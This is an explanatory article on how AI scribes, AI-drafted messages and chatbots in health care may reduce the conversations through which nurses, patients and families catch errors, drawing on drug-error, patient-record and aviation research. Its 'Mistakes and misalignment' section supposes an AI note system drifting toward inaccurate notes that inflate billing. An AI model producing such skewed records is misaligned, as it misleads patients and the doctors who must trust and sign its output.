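# AI intermediaries and the human relationships that catch errors

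## What is the worry about AI standing between professionals and the people they serve?

An AI intermediary is an AI system that carries, writes or replaces communication between a professional and the person served, or between two professionals. Most of the evidence about them comes from health care, where software now drafts doctors' notes from the audio of consultations, proposes answers to patients' messages, and sometimes answers patients without a clinician. Professionals make mistakes, and the person who notices is often someone nearby, such as a nurse who questions an order or a patient who hears her own story repeated back wrongly. The worry is that AI intermediaries reduce the contact that lets people notice these mistakes, and that nothing replaces it.

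Adewuyi's *From Aquaphor to Alcohol* describes a small case of this kind from a parent's side. At a six-month-old's check-up, the doctor asked what the parent had put on a patch of dry skin on the baby's face, and the parent said Aquaphor, an ointment. The doctor was using an ambient scribe, which is AI that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and the draft had "alcohol" instead. The doctor signed the note, and the parent found the error after it was posted on the portal where patients read their records.

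Nobody could catch the error at the consultation, the earliest opportunity, because the wrong word existed only in the software's draft and was never spoken aloud. The parent said the right word, and the doctor may well have heard it correctly. If the doctor had misheard it as the software did, there is a fair chance the doctor would have asked the parent about it, since, as Adewuyi remarks, it takes no medical degree to wonder why anyone would put alcohol on a baby's face.

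The next chance to catch the error came when the doctor had to sign the draft. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, calls the clinician the "final filter" for what an AI system produces, and gives several reasons to expect clinicians to miss errors. People monitor a machine less closely when it rarely fails. They rely on it most when they are short of time, which is often why they have the machine. They also remember what they have written better than what they have only read, so a doctor who did not write the note may have a weaker memory of the visit to check it against. Adewuyi thinks the doctor was probably not listening, having left that job to the recorder. This is a guess from one side of the visit, and a doctor who listened well could still skim a fluent paragraph and sign it.

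After the signature, correcting the error depended on the parent opening the portal, reading the note closely and remembering the conversation. If the parent had never logged in, "alcohol" would have stayed in the record, and the next clinician might have asked about it or taken it as fact. *Beware of silent mistakes of ambient scribes*, in Alberta Doctors' Digest, illustrates how a wrong word can come to be treated as fact. A patient has pain in the right knee, but the scribe records the left, and the left knee then appears on the X-ray request and later in the referral to a surgeon. Anyone handling the request or referral could catch the mistake by asking the patient which knee hurts.

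KevinMD's *The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice* (2026) passes on a more alarming story. A woman whose doctor had begun using an ambient scribe asked for her records before seeing a specialist and found a diagnosis of breast cancer, which she had never had. The doctor had not meant to add the diagnosis and did not notice it before finalising the chart.

In both of these reported cases, the doctor's review missed the error and the patient's side caught it by reading. The cases can't show how often this happens, because errors that nobody notices don't get reported.

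### The argument in steps

Four terms help to state the worry precisely. An informal channel is contact that nobody designed as a check but that brings errors to light, as when two parents chatting at the school gate discover that one of them has the wrong date for the class trip. A formal check is a review step that a rule or procedure requires, such as a second signature on large bank payments or a pharmacist's verification of each hospital prescription. Interception means noticing and correcting an error before it reaches the person it would harm, as when a waiter spots peanuts on a plate meant for an allergic customer and takes it back to the kitchen. The catch rate is the share of errors made at one step that people intercept at later steps. If a writer makes twenty spelling mistakes and a proofreader corrects fifteen, the catch rate is 75%.

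The argument then runs as follows:

1. Professionals make errors often.
2. Colleagues and the people served catch many of these errors through informal channels.
3. AI intermediaries reduce that contact, or change it so that it catches less.
4. Institutions do not count the catches that stop happening.
5. So more errors may reach people even while every step that institutions measure improves.

Steps 1 to 3 are empirical, and researchers can test them by counting errors, recording who catches them, and comparing places with and without the AI. Step 3 is the hardest to judge in advance, because a scribe that lets a doctor look away from the keyboard may also lead the doctor to pay less attention to the note. Step 4 is also empirical, but it concerns record-keeping rather than care. A pharmacist who rejects a prescription usually leaves some trace. When a parent says "no, Aquaphor" and the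 doctor corrects the word mid-sentence, nobody records it, so the hospital's figures would stay the same if such exchanges stopped.

Step 5 is an inference, and a little arithmetic shows what it needs. Let *E* be the number of errors that enter the record, *f* the share that formal checks catch, and *i* the share of the remainder that informal channels catch. The number of errors that get through is

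*E* × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *i*).

In an invented example, a clinic's notes contain 100 errors a month before it adopts AI. Review before signing catches half of them, conversation catches 60% of the other 50, and 20 get through. With the AI, the drafts contain 80 errors and a better review screen helps doctors catch 60% of those, which leaves 32. If conversation now catches a quarter of the 32, 24 errors get through, so the clinic has become less safe even though its dashboard shows fewer draft errors and a higher catch rate at review. If conversation still catches half, 16 get through and the clinic is safer. The break-even value of *i*, the share of remaining errors that conversation catches, is 37.5%. The clinic can't tell whether it is above or below that because it never measured *i*.

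So steps 1 to 4 establish the conclusion only if the loss of informal catches outweighs whatever the AI improves. The formula assumes, in the AI's favour, that the remaining errors are as easy to spot as the old ones were. Adewuyi doubts this, arguing that AI note-takers produce text convincing enough for readers to take at face value.

### Mistakes and misalignment

Writing "alcohol" for "Aquaphor" was a mistake. The words sound a little alike, nobody gained from the swap, and there is no reason to expect the same error in the next baby's note. Misalignment, by contrast, is when a system consistently pursues something other than what the people it serves want or need. For example, a video service whose owner has tuned it to keep people watching will offer clip after clip, every night, to viewers who would rather be asleep.

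The same thing could happen in a clinic that uses AI to write its notes. Suppose the system's developer releases a new version every few weeks and keeps the versions hospitals like best, which are the ones whose notes bring in the most money. Nobody asks for false notes, but over a year the notes become inaccurate in ways that increase billing. A note lists an old condition as current, or records a fuller examination than the doctor performed. Each inaccuracy is small, and each note reads well enough for a busy doctor to sign.

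This drift adds up because it goes one way, whereas mistakes scatter in all directions. It is also harder for a reviewer to see. A doctor who checks one note against one visit will take a slightly generous description for a judgement call. The pattern shows only when somebody compares several notes or when people talk. For example, a patient asks a nurse why her record lists a lung disease, and the nurse remembers another patient asking the same thing last week.

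The system is invented, but AI documentation is already connected to payment. In a national survey of 2,203 US hospitals, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 45% used AI to generate or suggest billing codes from the patient's chart. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* cites two analyses at major academic medical centres that found a modest rise in relative value units, the measure US payers use to price clinicians' work, alongside the adoption of ambient AI. The same rise would occur if doctors saw more patients or if their notes began to record all the work they did, so it is not evidence of drift.

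### Where the AI stands

*Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, 2025) treats large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, as a third participant in what used to be a relationship between two people. *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (Sim and Choo, 2026) draws on studies of peer support and end-of-life care planning, and argues that such a participant mainly changes who speaks, who decides and who bears responsibility. How much changes depends on which of three positions the AI takes.

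An AI intermediary can write the record, as the ambient scribe did in the Aquaphor case. Doctor and patient still meet and can communicate informally, but the doctor no longer writes up the conversation and so loses that chance to notice that something does not fit.

AI can draft what one party says to the other. When a patient sends a question through an online portal, for example, the software proposes an answer, and a clinician is meant to check it before sending it. The clinician is still involved, but as an editor, and the patient cannot easily tell which sentences the clinician came up with and which the clinician only approved.

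AI can also replace one party. Campos describes a patient who had been messaging "Jennifer" at her clinic about refills and an appointment, with some friendly chat about personal matters. When the patient arrived and asked to say hello, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot. No member of staff had been on the other end to notice anything odd she might have let slip. The same is true when people ask a general-purpose chatbot a health question at home.

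All three are now common in the United States. Richwine and colleagues surveyed hospitals from April to October 2025 and found ambient documentation in 73% of them, AI-written portal messages in 42% and patient-facing chatbots in 32%. The share of hospitals using any generative AI was 77%, up from 32% a year earlier. AI also mediates between professionals, since 33% of hospitals used it to summarise charts when one nurse hands a patient over to another.

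Surveys from 2026 show a similar order. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports a market-research poll of executives at 120 health systems. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association asked doctors in January and February about their own practice. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled the public, asking 1,343 adults about their use of chatbots for health information over the past year.

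| Position of the AI | Hospitals, 2025: Richwine and colleagues | Health systems, 2026: Fierce Healthcare | Individuals, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the record | 73% | 68% | 28% of physicians: AMA |
| Drafts one party's words | 42% | 36% | 19% of physicians: AMA |
| Replaces one party | 32% | 25% (administrative chatbots) | 32% of adults: KFF |

The columns measure different things. A hospital counts as a user if it applies the tool anywhere, which helps explain why the share of hospitals is much higher than the share of doctors. The AMA's 28% also combines visit notes with billing codes and charts, although Doximity, a network for medical professionals, got almost the same figure, 29%, when it asked its members about voice-based documentation tools such as ambient scribes. Use was lower in Britain, where 14% of 1,003 general practitioners said in August 2025 that they used ambient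 scribes, according to *Ambient AI in primary care*. About a third of those users reported errors "often" or "always".

The two 32% figures in the bottom row match by coincidence. The one for adults matters more to the argument because those people may have no professional involved in the exchange. Of the adults who had asked a chatbot about their physical health, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who had asked about their mental health, 42% followed up with a mental health professional. For the rest, any error in the chatbot's answer or in their own description of the problem had to be caught some other way.

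People who think the worry is overblown have two main replies. First, they say AI frees time and attention for people, through what the cardiologist Eric Topol has called "keyboard liberation", so step 3 may have the direction of the change wrong. Second, they say human talk is a leading source of error, especially at a handoff, when responsibility for a patient passes from one person or team to another. An AI that replaced some of that talk, they argue, might prevent more errors than it let through.

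## How many errors do colleagues and patients catch?

Step 2 of the argument is that colleagues and the people served catch many of the errors that professionals make. The most detailed counts are of drug errors in hospitals. Usually a doctor orders a drug, a clerk or nurse copies the order onto the ward's medication sheet, the pharmacy dispenses the drug and a nurse gives it to the patient. Researchers can therefore ask where each error began and who, if anyone, stopped it.

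### Drug errors on hospital wards

In *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995) looked for medication errors in 11 units of two Boston teaching hospitals from February to July 1993. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least once a day, asked staff about possible errors and went through every patient's record. When they found an error, someone from the same profession interviewed each person involved and promised confidentiality. The team counted only errors that had injured a patient or might have, and found 334.

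| Where the error occurred | Errors | Intercepted | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the drug | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Clerk or nurse copies and verifies the order | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Pharmacy dispenses the drug | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Nurse gives the drug | 126 | 2 | 2% |
| All steps | 334 | 91 | 27% |

Colleagues caught nearly half of the errors doctors made when ordering drugs. Nurses caught 55 and pharmacists caught 8. Nurses made almost as many errors when giving drugs, but hardly anyone caught those. Among wrong doses alone, colleagues caught 35 of the 50 that doctors ordered but only 2 of the 34 that arose when nurses gave the drug. The likely reason for the difference is that several people handle an order after the doctor writes it, whereas only the patient is left to check after a nurse gives an injection. Most nurses in the study also worked alone most of the time.

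The team's counting method could exaggerate this pattern. If a doctor ordered an overdose, the pharmacy dispensed it and a nurse gave it, the team recorded three errors, because the pharmacist and the nurse each had a chance to stop it. Some of the nurses' 126 errors were failures to catch someone else's. But only 55 of the 264 events involved more than one step, so at least 71 of the nurses' errors began with the nurse, and the catch rate for those is still below 3%.

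The study doesn't separate formal from informal checks, so its 48% catch rate covers both. Checking orders was part of a nurse's job. One of the hospitals, for example, required nurses to compare each drug with the patient's recorded allergies before giving it. Nurses intercepted ten orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy, and gave the drug in five other cases. Some of the ten catches may have come from the required comparison and others from a nurse remembering what a patient had told her.

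A nurse who noticed a problem usually had to talk to someone to get it fixed. Nurses and pharmacists sometimes could not tell which doctor had written a doubtful order, or could not reach that doctor. Some who did raise a question were rebuffed and knew of no workable way to take the matter further. Leape and colleagues attributed 17 errors to poor communication between services and 4 to the lack of a good way to settle disagreements.

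The true catch rate could be higher or lower than the study's figure. If a nurse questioned a doctor's wrong telephone order before writing it down, the error left no record. Leape and colleagues thought such cases might make the true rate considerably higher. The figure also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and counting those would lower it.

Leape's team traced 78% of the errors to seven weaknesses, all involving poor access to information, and called for hospitals to computerise faster rather than to protect conversation. One of the two hospitals had just introduced computerised order entry, in which doctors enter orders directly and the software suggests doses and warns about allergies. The team expected this to prevent errors and help people catch the ones that remained. They also pointed out that passing an order through many people creates errors as well as chances to find them.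 At the same time, the hospitals were bringing pharmacists onto ward rounds, which added another person to the conversation.

Doctors still wrote most orders by hand in 1993, but newer studies suggest that the basic pattern still holds. Cottell, Wätterbjörk and Hälleberg Nyman (2020), in *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals*, analysed 775 incident reports from Swedish hospitals in 2016 and 2017. Errors were as common in prescribing as in giving drugs, but errors in giving drugs reached patients more often.

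People still find problems in orders that arrive by computer. *Pharmacists' Interventions on Electronic Prescriptions from Various Specialty Wards* reports that pharmacists at a Malaysian hospital formally checked 357,760 electronic prescriptions in a year and proposed changes to 3.3% of them. Prescribers accepted 95.5% of the proposals. Nurses in Saudi hospitals, interviewed for *It's Not Just a System Error*, had electronic alerts for allergies and duplicate drugs, but still described stopping their preparations to phone the doctor when a dose or its timing looked wrong.

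### How far errors would have to fall

The Boston figures give a rough idea of how many errors a new system would have to prevent to make up for a fall in the catch rate.

Let *c* be the catch rate for formal and informal checks together, so that 1 − *c* replaces (1 − *f*)(1 − *i*) in the earlier formula. With *E*₀ errors and a catch rate of *c*₀ before the change, and *E*₁ and *c*₁ after it, the number of errors that get through stays the same when

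*E*₁ / *E*₀ = (1 − *c*₀) / (1 − *c*₁).

In Boston, nurses caught 55 of the 130 ordering errors, pharmacists caught 8, and the other 67 got through. If a change halved the nurses' catches and left the pharmacists' as they were, the catch rate would fall from 48% to 27%. About 95 errors would get through if doctors made as many as before, and doctors would have to make about 29% fewer to keep that number at 67. If the nurses caught none and the pharmacists still caught 8, the catch rate would be 6%. Then 122 errors would get through, and doctors would have to make about 45% fewer to keep that number at 67.

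If checks catch half as many errors as before, people must make fewer errors to compensate, and the reduction must be larger where the checks worked better. Colleagues caught 70% of the wrong doses that doctors ordered. If they caught only 35%, doctors would have to make 54% fewer dosing errors to keep the number of uncaught errors the same.

This calculation is only an illustration, because the Boston data don't show that an AI system would halve the number of errors nurses catch, or reduce it at all. It also assumes that pharmacists would catch none of the errors nurses no longer caught, and that the remaining errors would be as dangerous as the old ones. A system that prevented every tenfold overdose but let through some late doses could make patients safer even with a much lower catch rate. Large reductions are also possible for some kinds of error. Leape's team expected computerised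 order entry to eliminate copying errors, which made up 12% of their total, because nobody would need to copy the orders.

### Catches that nobody reports

The Boston team relied mainly on records and staff reports, but watching people work turns up far more. *Recovery from medical errors* (2006) used data collected over 147 days in a ten-bed coronary care unit, including 150 hours of observing nurses at work. The study found 142 recovered errors, meaning errors that staff noticed and whose harm they prevented or limited. Staff intercepted 69% of these before they reached the patient. Another 13% reached the patient, but someone acted before they did harm, and in the remaining 18% someone kept the harm from getting worse.

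The researchers counted only errors that somebody had recovered, so the 69% is not a catch rate and doesn't show how many errors the staff missed.

The study is more useful for showing how little of this activity gets reported. The observers saw 86 of the 142 recoveries in their 150 hours, about one every 1.75 hours. Only the other 56 came from incident reports, including reports the researchers had requested. This supports step 4 of the argument, because if nurses on this unit had stopped catching errors, the incident reports would have shown only a small part of the loss.

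Errors can be just as hard to see in official figures. *What are incident reports telling us?*, by Westbrook, Li and colleagues, compared medication errors found through audit and observation at two Australian hospitals with those reported by staff. According to Macquarie University's *study medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*, observers saw a clinical error, such as a wrong dose, in 27.4% of drug administrations, and staff had reported none of these errors.

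In *Role of registered nurses in error prevention, discovery and correction* (Rogers, Dean and colleagues, 2008), 502 critical care nurses filled in a logbook every day for 28 days. They recorded 367 errors and had caught 43 of them, or 12%, before they reached the patient. The most common errors were mistakes in giving drugs, which hardly anybody caught in Boston either. The logbooks depended on what busy nurses noticed and were willing to write down. All 367 errors came from 184 of the nurses. The other 318 recorded none in four weeks, which is hard to reconcile with what the observers saw in the coronary care unit.

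An online survey that asked critical care nurses about the previous year produced a far larger number. The 345 who answered said they had caught 18,578 errors, about one a week each, and rated 4,183 of them potentially lethal. Few people can remember a year of near misses accurately. The researchers also asked contacts to pass the survey on, which probably attracted nurses with an interest in the subject. The survey makes it plausible that catching errors is a routine part of nursing, but its total is not a reliable estimate.

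### What patients and families catch

Patients can catch errors that no colleague can see, because they know what they told the doctor and which knee hurts. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020), the largest study of this, surveyed patients of three US health systems that let them read their visit notes online. The survey dates from 2017, well before ambient scribes were common. Of the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note in the past year, 21% said they had found a mistake at some point, not counting spelling and typing errors, and 42% of those patients considered it serious.

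Some of the mistakes could have changed treatment. One patient found a tenfold dosing error in a note that another doctor was using for an infusion. Another noticed that the summary of a cancer pathology report listed two affected lymph nodes, while the full report listed three. The doctor had read only the summary and changed the treatment plan after the patient pointed this out. A pianist who had made an appointment about hand pain found that the note recorded none. Another 23 patients found notes about somebody else.

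The 21% is a share of patients rather than of notes, and it was higher among those who had read more notes. Of patients who had read one note, 10% had found a mistake, compared with 27% of those who had read four or more. Smaller surveys found lower figures, with 18% of 445 patients in *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* and 12% of 210 in *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*.

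Bell and colleagues did not check the patients' reports against the records, and some reports may have been disagreements with the doctor rather than errors. Only 22% of the people invited responded. The survey also doesn't provide a catch rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes the patients overlooked. They may have overlooked many. Among patients with a master's degree or doctorate, 26% had found a mistake, compared with 12% of those with no education beyond high school. Highly educated patients' notes are unlikely to contain twice as many errors, so much of the gap probably reflects who reads closely and feels able to judge.

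Relatives catch errors too, often in passing. In *The Family's Contribution to Patient Safety*, a nurse recalls a relative pointing out that a patient's wristband, which hospitals use to check identity, had another person's name on it.

*Parental involvement in paediatric patient safety incidents in general practice* (Purchase, McFadzean and colleagues, 2025) examined 374 incident reports from England and Wales that involved a parent. Parents helped to limit the problem in 287 of them and prevented harm or further harm in 156. One child with an infection was prescribed fluoxetine, an antidepressant, instead of the antibiotic flucloxacillin, and took it for a while before a parent noticed. In another case, neither an out-of-hours service nor the family's GP arranged tests for a child who was losing weight and constantly thirsty. The parents took the child to an emergency department, where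 doctors diagnosed a dangerous complication of diabetes.

Parents had contributed to the problem in the other 87 reports, for example by leaving out details that a nurse needed before giving a vaccine. The researchers selected reports that mentioned parents, so the proportions do not show how often parents catch errors in general. The sample would also have missed any case in which a parent queried a dose, the GP corrected it and nobody filed a report.

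In England, Martha's Rule lets patients, relatives and staff request an urgent review by a different team when they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis at 13 after staff failed to act adequately on her parents' worries. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) covers 13,481 calls since September 2024, of which 72% came from families and carers. About a third of the calls, 4,336, concerned a patient who was acutely deteriorating. Of these, 574 led to a transfer to intensive care or other specialist care, and 1,930 led to some other change in treatment.

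Hospitals already checked for deterioration with an early warning score, which staff calculate from measurements such as heart rate and temperature. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration between June 2025 and March 2026. In 81% of those cases the score would not have triggered a review, but more than two-thirds of these patients were then transferred or had their treatment changed.

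This is good evidence that people notice things a formal check misses. The 81% is probably an overestimate of how often the score fails, because a patient whose score triggers a review is already getting attention, so the family has less reason to call. A change in treatment also doesn't prove that anyone had made a mistake. Only 29% of calls from families concerned acute deterioration, compared with 60% of calls from staff. Hospital emergency departments are due to adopt the rule by March 2028, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026).

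Noticing an error helps only if somebody corrects it, and many patients never report what they find. *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record of Mental Health Care* describes a Swedish national survey in which about 42% of people who had found an error or omission in their records did nothing about it. A review, *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access*, cites a study in which 56% of parents who found an error in their child's record reported it, and another in which 64% of adolescents who found one in their own record did not act. In Bell's survey, some patients who reported errors got a quick correction, but others spent months trying or never heard back.

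Sweden also tried letting patients write corrections next to their notes. Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund (2026), in *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, studied Uppsala, the only region where patients could make these comments visible to staff. The region has about 400,000 inhabitants, and 659 patients left comments there between 2015 and 2021. Patients had to switch the function on at every login, and few people knew about it. Of 1,655 meaningful comments, 36% concerned something the patient considered wrong or missing in the record. One patient wrote that the note recorded the right foot instead of the left. Staff saw a small symbol in the record when a patient had commented, but they had no duty to read the comment. Sweden removed the function at the end of 2021 and has not brought it back.

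## Why can a conversation catch an error that a record lets through?

The patient in Uppsala whose notes named the wrong foot could only leave a comment and hope that someone opened it. If the doctor had said "so it's the right foot" during the visit, the patient could have answered "no, the left", and the doctor would have corrected the mistake within seconds. Readers of a written note rarely get that chance, because the writer has usually moved on to other work by the time anyone reads it.

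### How people check each other as they talk

Two people can talk efficiently because they share common ground, the things each knows and knows the other knows. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) described in *Grounding in Communication* how conversation adds to it, a process they called grounding. One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. The exchange is complete only when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. A nod is enough evidence in small talk, but people want more for a telephone number. Clark and Brennan cite a study of British calls to directory enquiries in which callers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time.

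Repeating something aloud exposes mishearings that neither person suspected. In one recorded exchange, a speaker gave an address as "forty-nine Skipton Place", the listener repeated "forty-one", and the speaker corrected it with "nine". The same thing happens when a nurse taking a telephone order for fifty milligrams reads back "fifteen" and the doctor says "no, five-zero". An ordinary answer can also expose a misunderstanding. If a doctor asks how the new tablets are going and the patient says "fine, I take both of them at breakfast", the doctor learns that the patient has misread a prescription for one a day, even though the patient doesn't know anything is wrong.

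*Communicating* (2003), a textbook chapter by the health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera, uses common ground, the knowledge people share, to explain why people who are close can discuss complicated matters in shorthand. Common ground can also make an error stand out. If a doctor and a nurse both know that a patient's kidneys are failing, and the doctor orders a drug that the kidneys have to clear, the nurse only has to say "with her kidneys?" for the doctor to see the problem. A stranger reading the order would see a normal dose. Common ground has to be maintained, and *Critical care physician cognitive task analysis* lists unclear roles, changing teams and frequent shift changes among the things that weaken it in intensive care.

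In research on conversation, "repair" means what speakers do to find and clear up a misunderstanding, as *Miscommunication in Doctor–Patient Communication* explains. People in the same room can also point and look, which helps when words are ambiguous. *Dissecting Common Ground* (Koschmann, Goodwin and colleagues, 2001) analyses a repair in the operating room of a teaching hospital, where someone was learning to recognise structures during endoscopic surgery. Two people looking at the same screen can easily understand "that one there", a description that would be useless in a written report.

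Clark and Brennan compared conversation with other media by listing eight features that affect grounding. Face-to-face talk has six of them: the two people share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive each message as it is produced, can respond while the other is still speaking, and take turns in order. Letters and email have only the other two, which let the reader go back over the message and the writer revise it before sending. A clinical note shares these advantages. A patient can reread it at home, as many of those in Bell's survey presumably did, and a doctor on another continent can read it years later.

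A listener can also hear when a speaker is unsure. In another of Clark and Brennan's examples, a speaker unsure of someone's name said "a man called Annegra?" and paused, and the listener supplied the right name, Allegra. A doctor who says "and she's on… metoprolol?" invites the same help from a nurse. The drug's name looks the same in a typed note whether the writer knew it or guessed.

People also notice how someone looks. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) followed 3,890 children seen in primary care in Flanders. Doctors judged 3,369 not to be seriously ill, but six of those later went into hospital with a serious infection. In two of the six, the doctor had recorded a feeling that something was wrong despite the examination. Doctors had the same feeling about 44 children who turned out not to have a serious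 infection. The feeling was more common when a child was drowsy or didn't laugh, and especially when parents said the illness was unlike any the child had had before. Six cases are too few to show how often such feelings help, but a doctor could easily leave both the child's manner and the parents' comparison out of a note.

Other useful details come up because conversations stray from their topic. In *Oh, by the way*, White, Levinson and Roter (1994) found that patients raised a new problem in the closing moments of 21% of recorded visits to doctors. For example, a doctor might recommend ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely, to a patient with a sore knee, who then mentions at the door that she has been taking her husband's blood thinners. A questionnaire about knees would probably not have included a question about that.

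A conversation can also fill gaps in the paperwork. *Reducing Errors in Transition from Acute Stroke Hospitalization to Inpatient Rehabilitation* compared about 50 stroke patients before and 50 after staff began giving a spoken handoff when patients moved to rehabilitation. Staff communicated the severity of the stroke in 74% of cases before the change and 92% after. The study was small, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other improvements made at the same time contributed to the increase.

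### What pilots overheard

People sometimes catch errors in conversations that don't involve them. For instance, a nurse at the next bed may hear a doctor quote yesterday's blood result. Some hospitals deliberately create this opportunity by having nurses hand over at the bedside, where patients and relatives can listen. In *Patient and Family Involvement in Nursing Bedside Handover*, one patient's husband said he could talk with the nurse and understand which drugs the staff had given, which he would need to know to notice a wrong one.

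Researchers have studied overhearing more closely in aviation. Aircraft in the same area share a radio frequency with the air traffic controller, so each crew hears what the controller and the other crews say to each other. Pilots call this the party line. In the early 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to move many of these exchanges to data link, which sends a text message to one aircraft only. The change made sense because radio channels were crowded, people misheard instructions, and a text message would let a crew reread a complicated one. But other crews would no longer hear these exchanges.

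Midkiff and Hansman's *Identification of Important "Party Line" Information Elements* (1992) surveyed American Airlines crew members in Chicago to find out what crews would lose. Of the 1,500 questionnaires left for them, 184 came back. Pilots gave the highest ratings to overheard reports of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and of another aircraft on the runway where they were about to land. One pilot had used the party line to catch "clearances given in error", because they did not fit the situation around the aircraft. The questionnaire also covered what pilots infer from a voice, such as how urgent a situation is or how experienced the controller is. International pilots compared the expected loss to flying in countries where they don't understand the background talk. Because only 12% of crew members responded, pilots who valued the party line were probably overrepresented.

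People can say that information is important without using it, so *'Party Line' Information Use Studies and Implications for ATC Datalink Communications* (Hansman, Pritchett and Midkiff, 1995) also describes a flight simulator experiment. Seven crews flew while scripted radio traffic gave them nine chances to overhear something that mattered. The researchers used recordings, switch positions and flight paths to judge whether each crew had noticed the information and whether it had acted on it.

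| What the crew could overhear | Crews scored | Noticed | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windshear ahead on final approach | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| New holding times that implied an unacceptable delay | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Turbulence ahead | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Another aircraft taxiing on after an instruction to stop | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| An aircraft still on the landing runway | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| A controller warning another pilot about the crew's aircraft | 7 | 6 | 0 |
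| A controller failing to give the crew its turn towards landing | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| A light aircraft heading into the crew's holding area | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| An aircraft crossing the runway before the crew's take-off | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Crews acted in 17 of the 20 cases that involved windshear, holding times or turbulence. These problems came at quiet moments, and crews could deal with them on their own authority. The remaining 40 cases all concerned other traffic. Crews noticed the problem in 26 of them but acted in only 2. When the controller failed to give a crew its turn, five of the six crews noticed and none acted.

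Hansman and colleagues thought the crews were reluctant to suggest that a controller had made an error because of something they had overheard. The crews watched more closely instead. Acting on a misunderstanding could also have been dangerous, since a crew that turned without permission might have flown into another aircraft's path. The counts are small, but they show that a crew can overhear a problem without getting it corrected, and that a busy crew can easily miss what it could have heard. Hansman's team concluded that the party line was a poor way to deliver important information, and that a well-designed data link could display the same information more reliably.

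Data link would also deprive crews who kept using the radio of information, because they would no longer hear the crews who had switched. The same could happen in a hospital. If half the doctors on a ward start asking software their questions, a nurse will overhear fewer questions even if she has changed nothing about her own work.

### Does the relationship matter, or only the extra pair of eyes?

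People can catch many errors without having a relationship with each other. Coiera and Tombs (1998), in *Communication behaviours in a hospital setting*, followed eight doctors and two nurses at a hospital in Bristol. Two of the doctors, working in different places, each ordered a portable X-ray without knowing that the other had done so. The radiographer phoned to ask and combined the two requests. Anyone who received both orders could have done the same. The Malaysian pharmacists also didn't need to know prescribers personally to get them to change thousands of electronic prescriptions.

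Knowing someone makes it easier to get a question answered. Doctors interviewed for *The performance of integrated health care networks in continuity of care*, a study of patients with chronic lung disease, said informal consultation was easier when they knew each other and worked in the same building. In *The complexities, coordination, culture and capacities*, staff at cancer clinics described speaking to a doctor between patients when the door was ajar, and knowing which colleague would answer an email quickly. A newcomer who spotted the same problem could spend an hour looking for someone to tell.

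Relationships also affect whether people admit to errors. Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied eight nursing units in two hospitals as part of the research that produced the Boston drug-error counts. Units whose staff rated the nurse manager more highly had more detected errors, the opposite of what she expected. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the ratings, visited the units and found that staff spoke more openly about mistakes where detected error rates were higher. Edmondson concluded that the well-led units were probably not making more errors, but were more willing to report and discuss them.

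Edmondson studied only eight units, and units with sicker patients who take more drugs might have more errors for that reason. Reporting an error afterwards is also different from intercepting it. Even so, her finding makes it harder to judge any new system by error reports. If reports fall after a hospital introduces an AI intermediary, staff may be making fewer errors, or they may have stopped telling each other about them.

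Rank can keep people quiet even when they have the facts. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (Hofling et al., 1966), an unknown doctor phoned 22 nurses and ordered twice the maximum daily dose printed on a drug's label. The researchers stopped 21 of them on the way to giving it. *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (Rank and Jacobson, 1977) repeated the experiment with Valium, which nurses knew well, and left them free to talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 prepared the overdose. The difference suggests that obedience depends on what people know and whom they can ask, but it doesn't isolate the effect of talking to a colleague, since nurses' attitudes to doctors may also have changed in the eleven years between the experiments.

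Leaders can also affect how safe staff feel speaking up. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making It Safe*, surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 newborn intensive care units. Staff in lower-status professions generally felt less safe speaking up, but the gap was smaller where the doctors in charge invited and appreciated other people's views. The survey measured how staff felt, not how many errors they stopped.

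If relationships help people catch errors, patients who keep the same doctor might do better. *Continuity of care with doctors* (Pereira Gray, Sidaway-Lee and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 22 observational studies from nine countries, and 18 found lower mortality among patients with greater continuity. *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality, acute hospitalisation, and use of out-of-hours care* (Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues, 2022), one of the largest later studies, used records of about 4.5 million Norwegians. People who had kept the same general practitioner for more than 15 years had 25% lower odds of dying and 28% lower odds of an emergency hospital admission than those who had been with theirs for a year or less.

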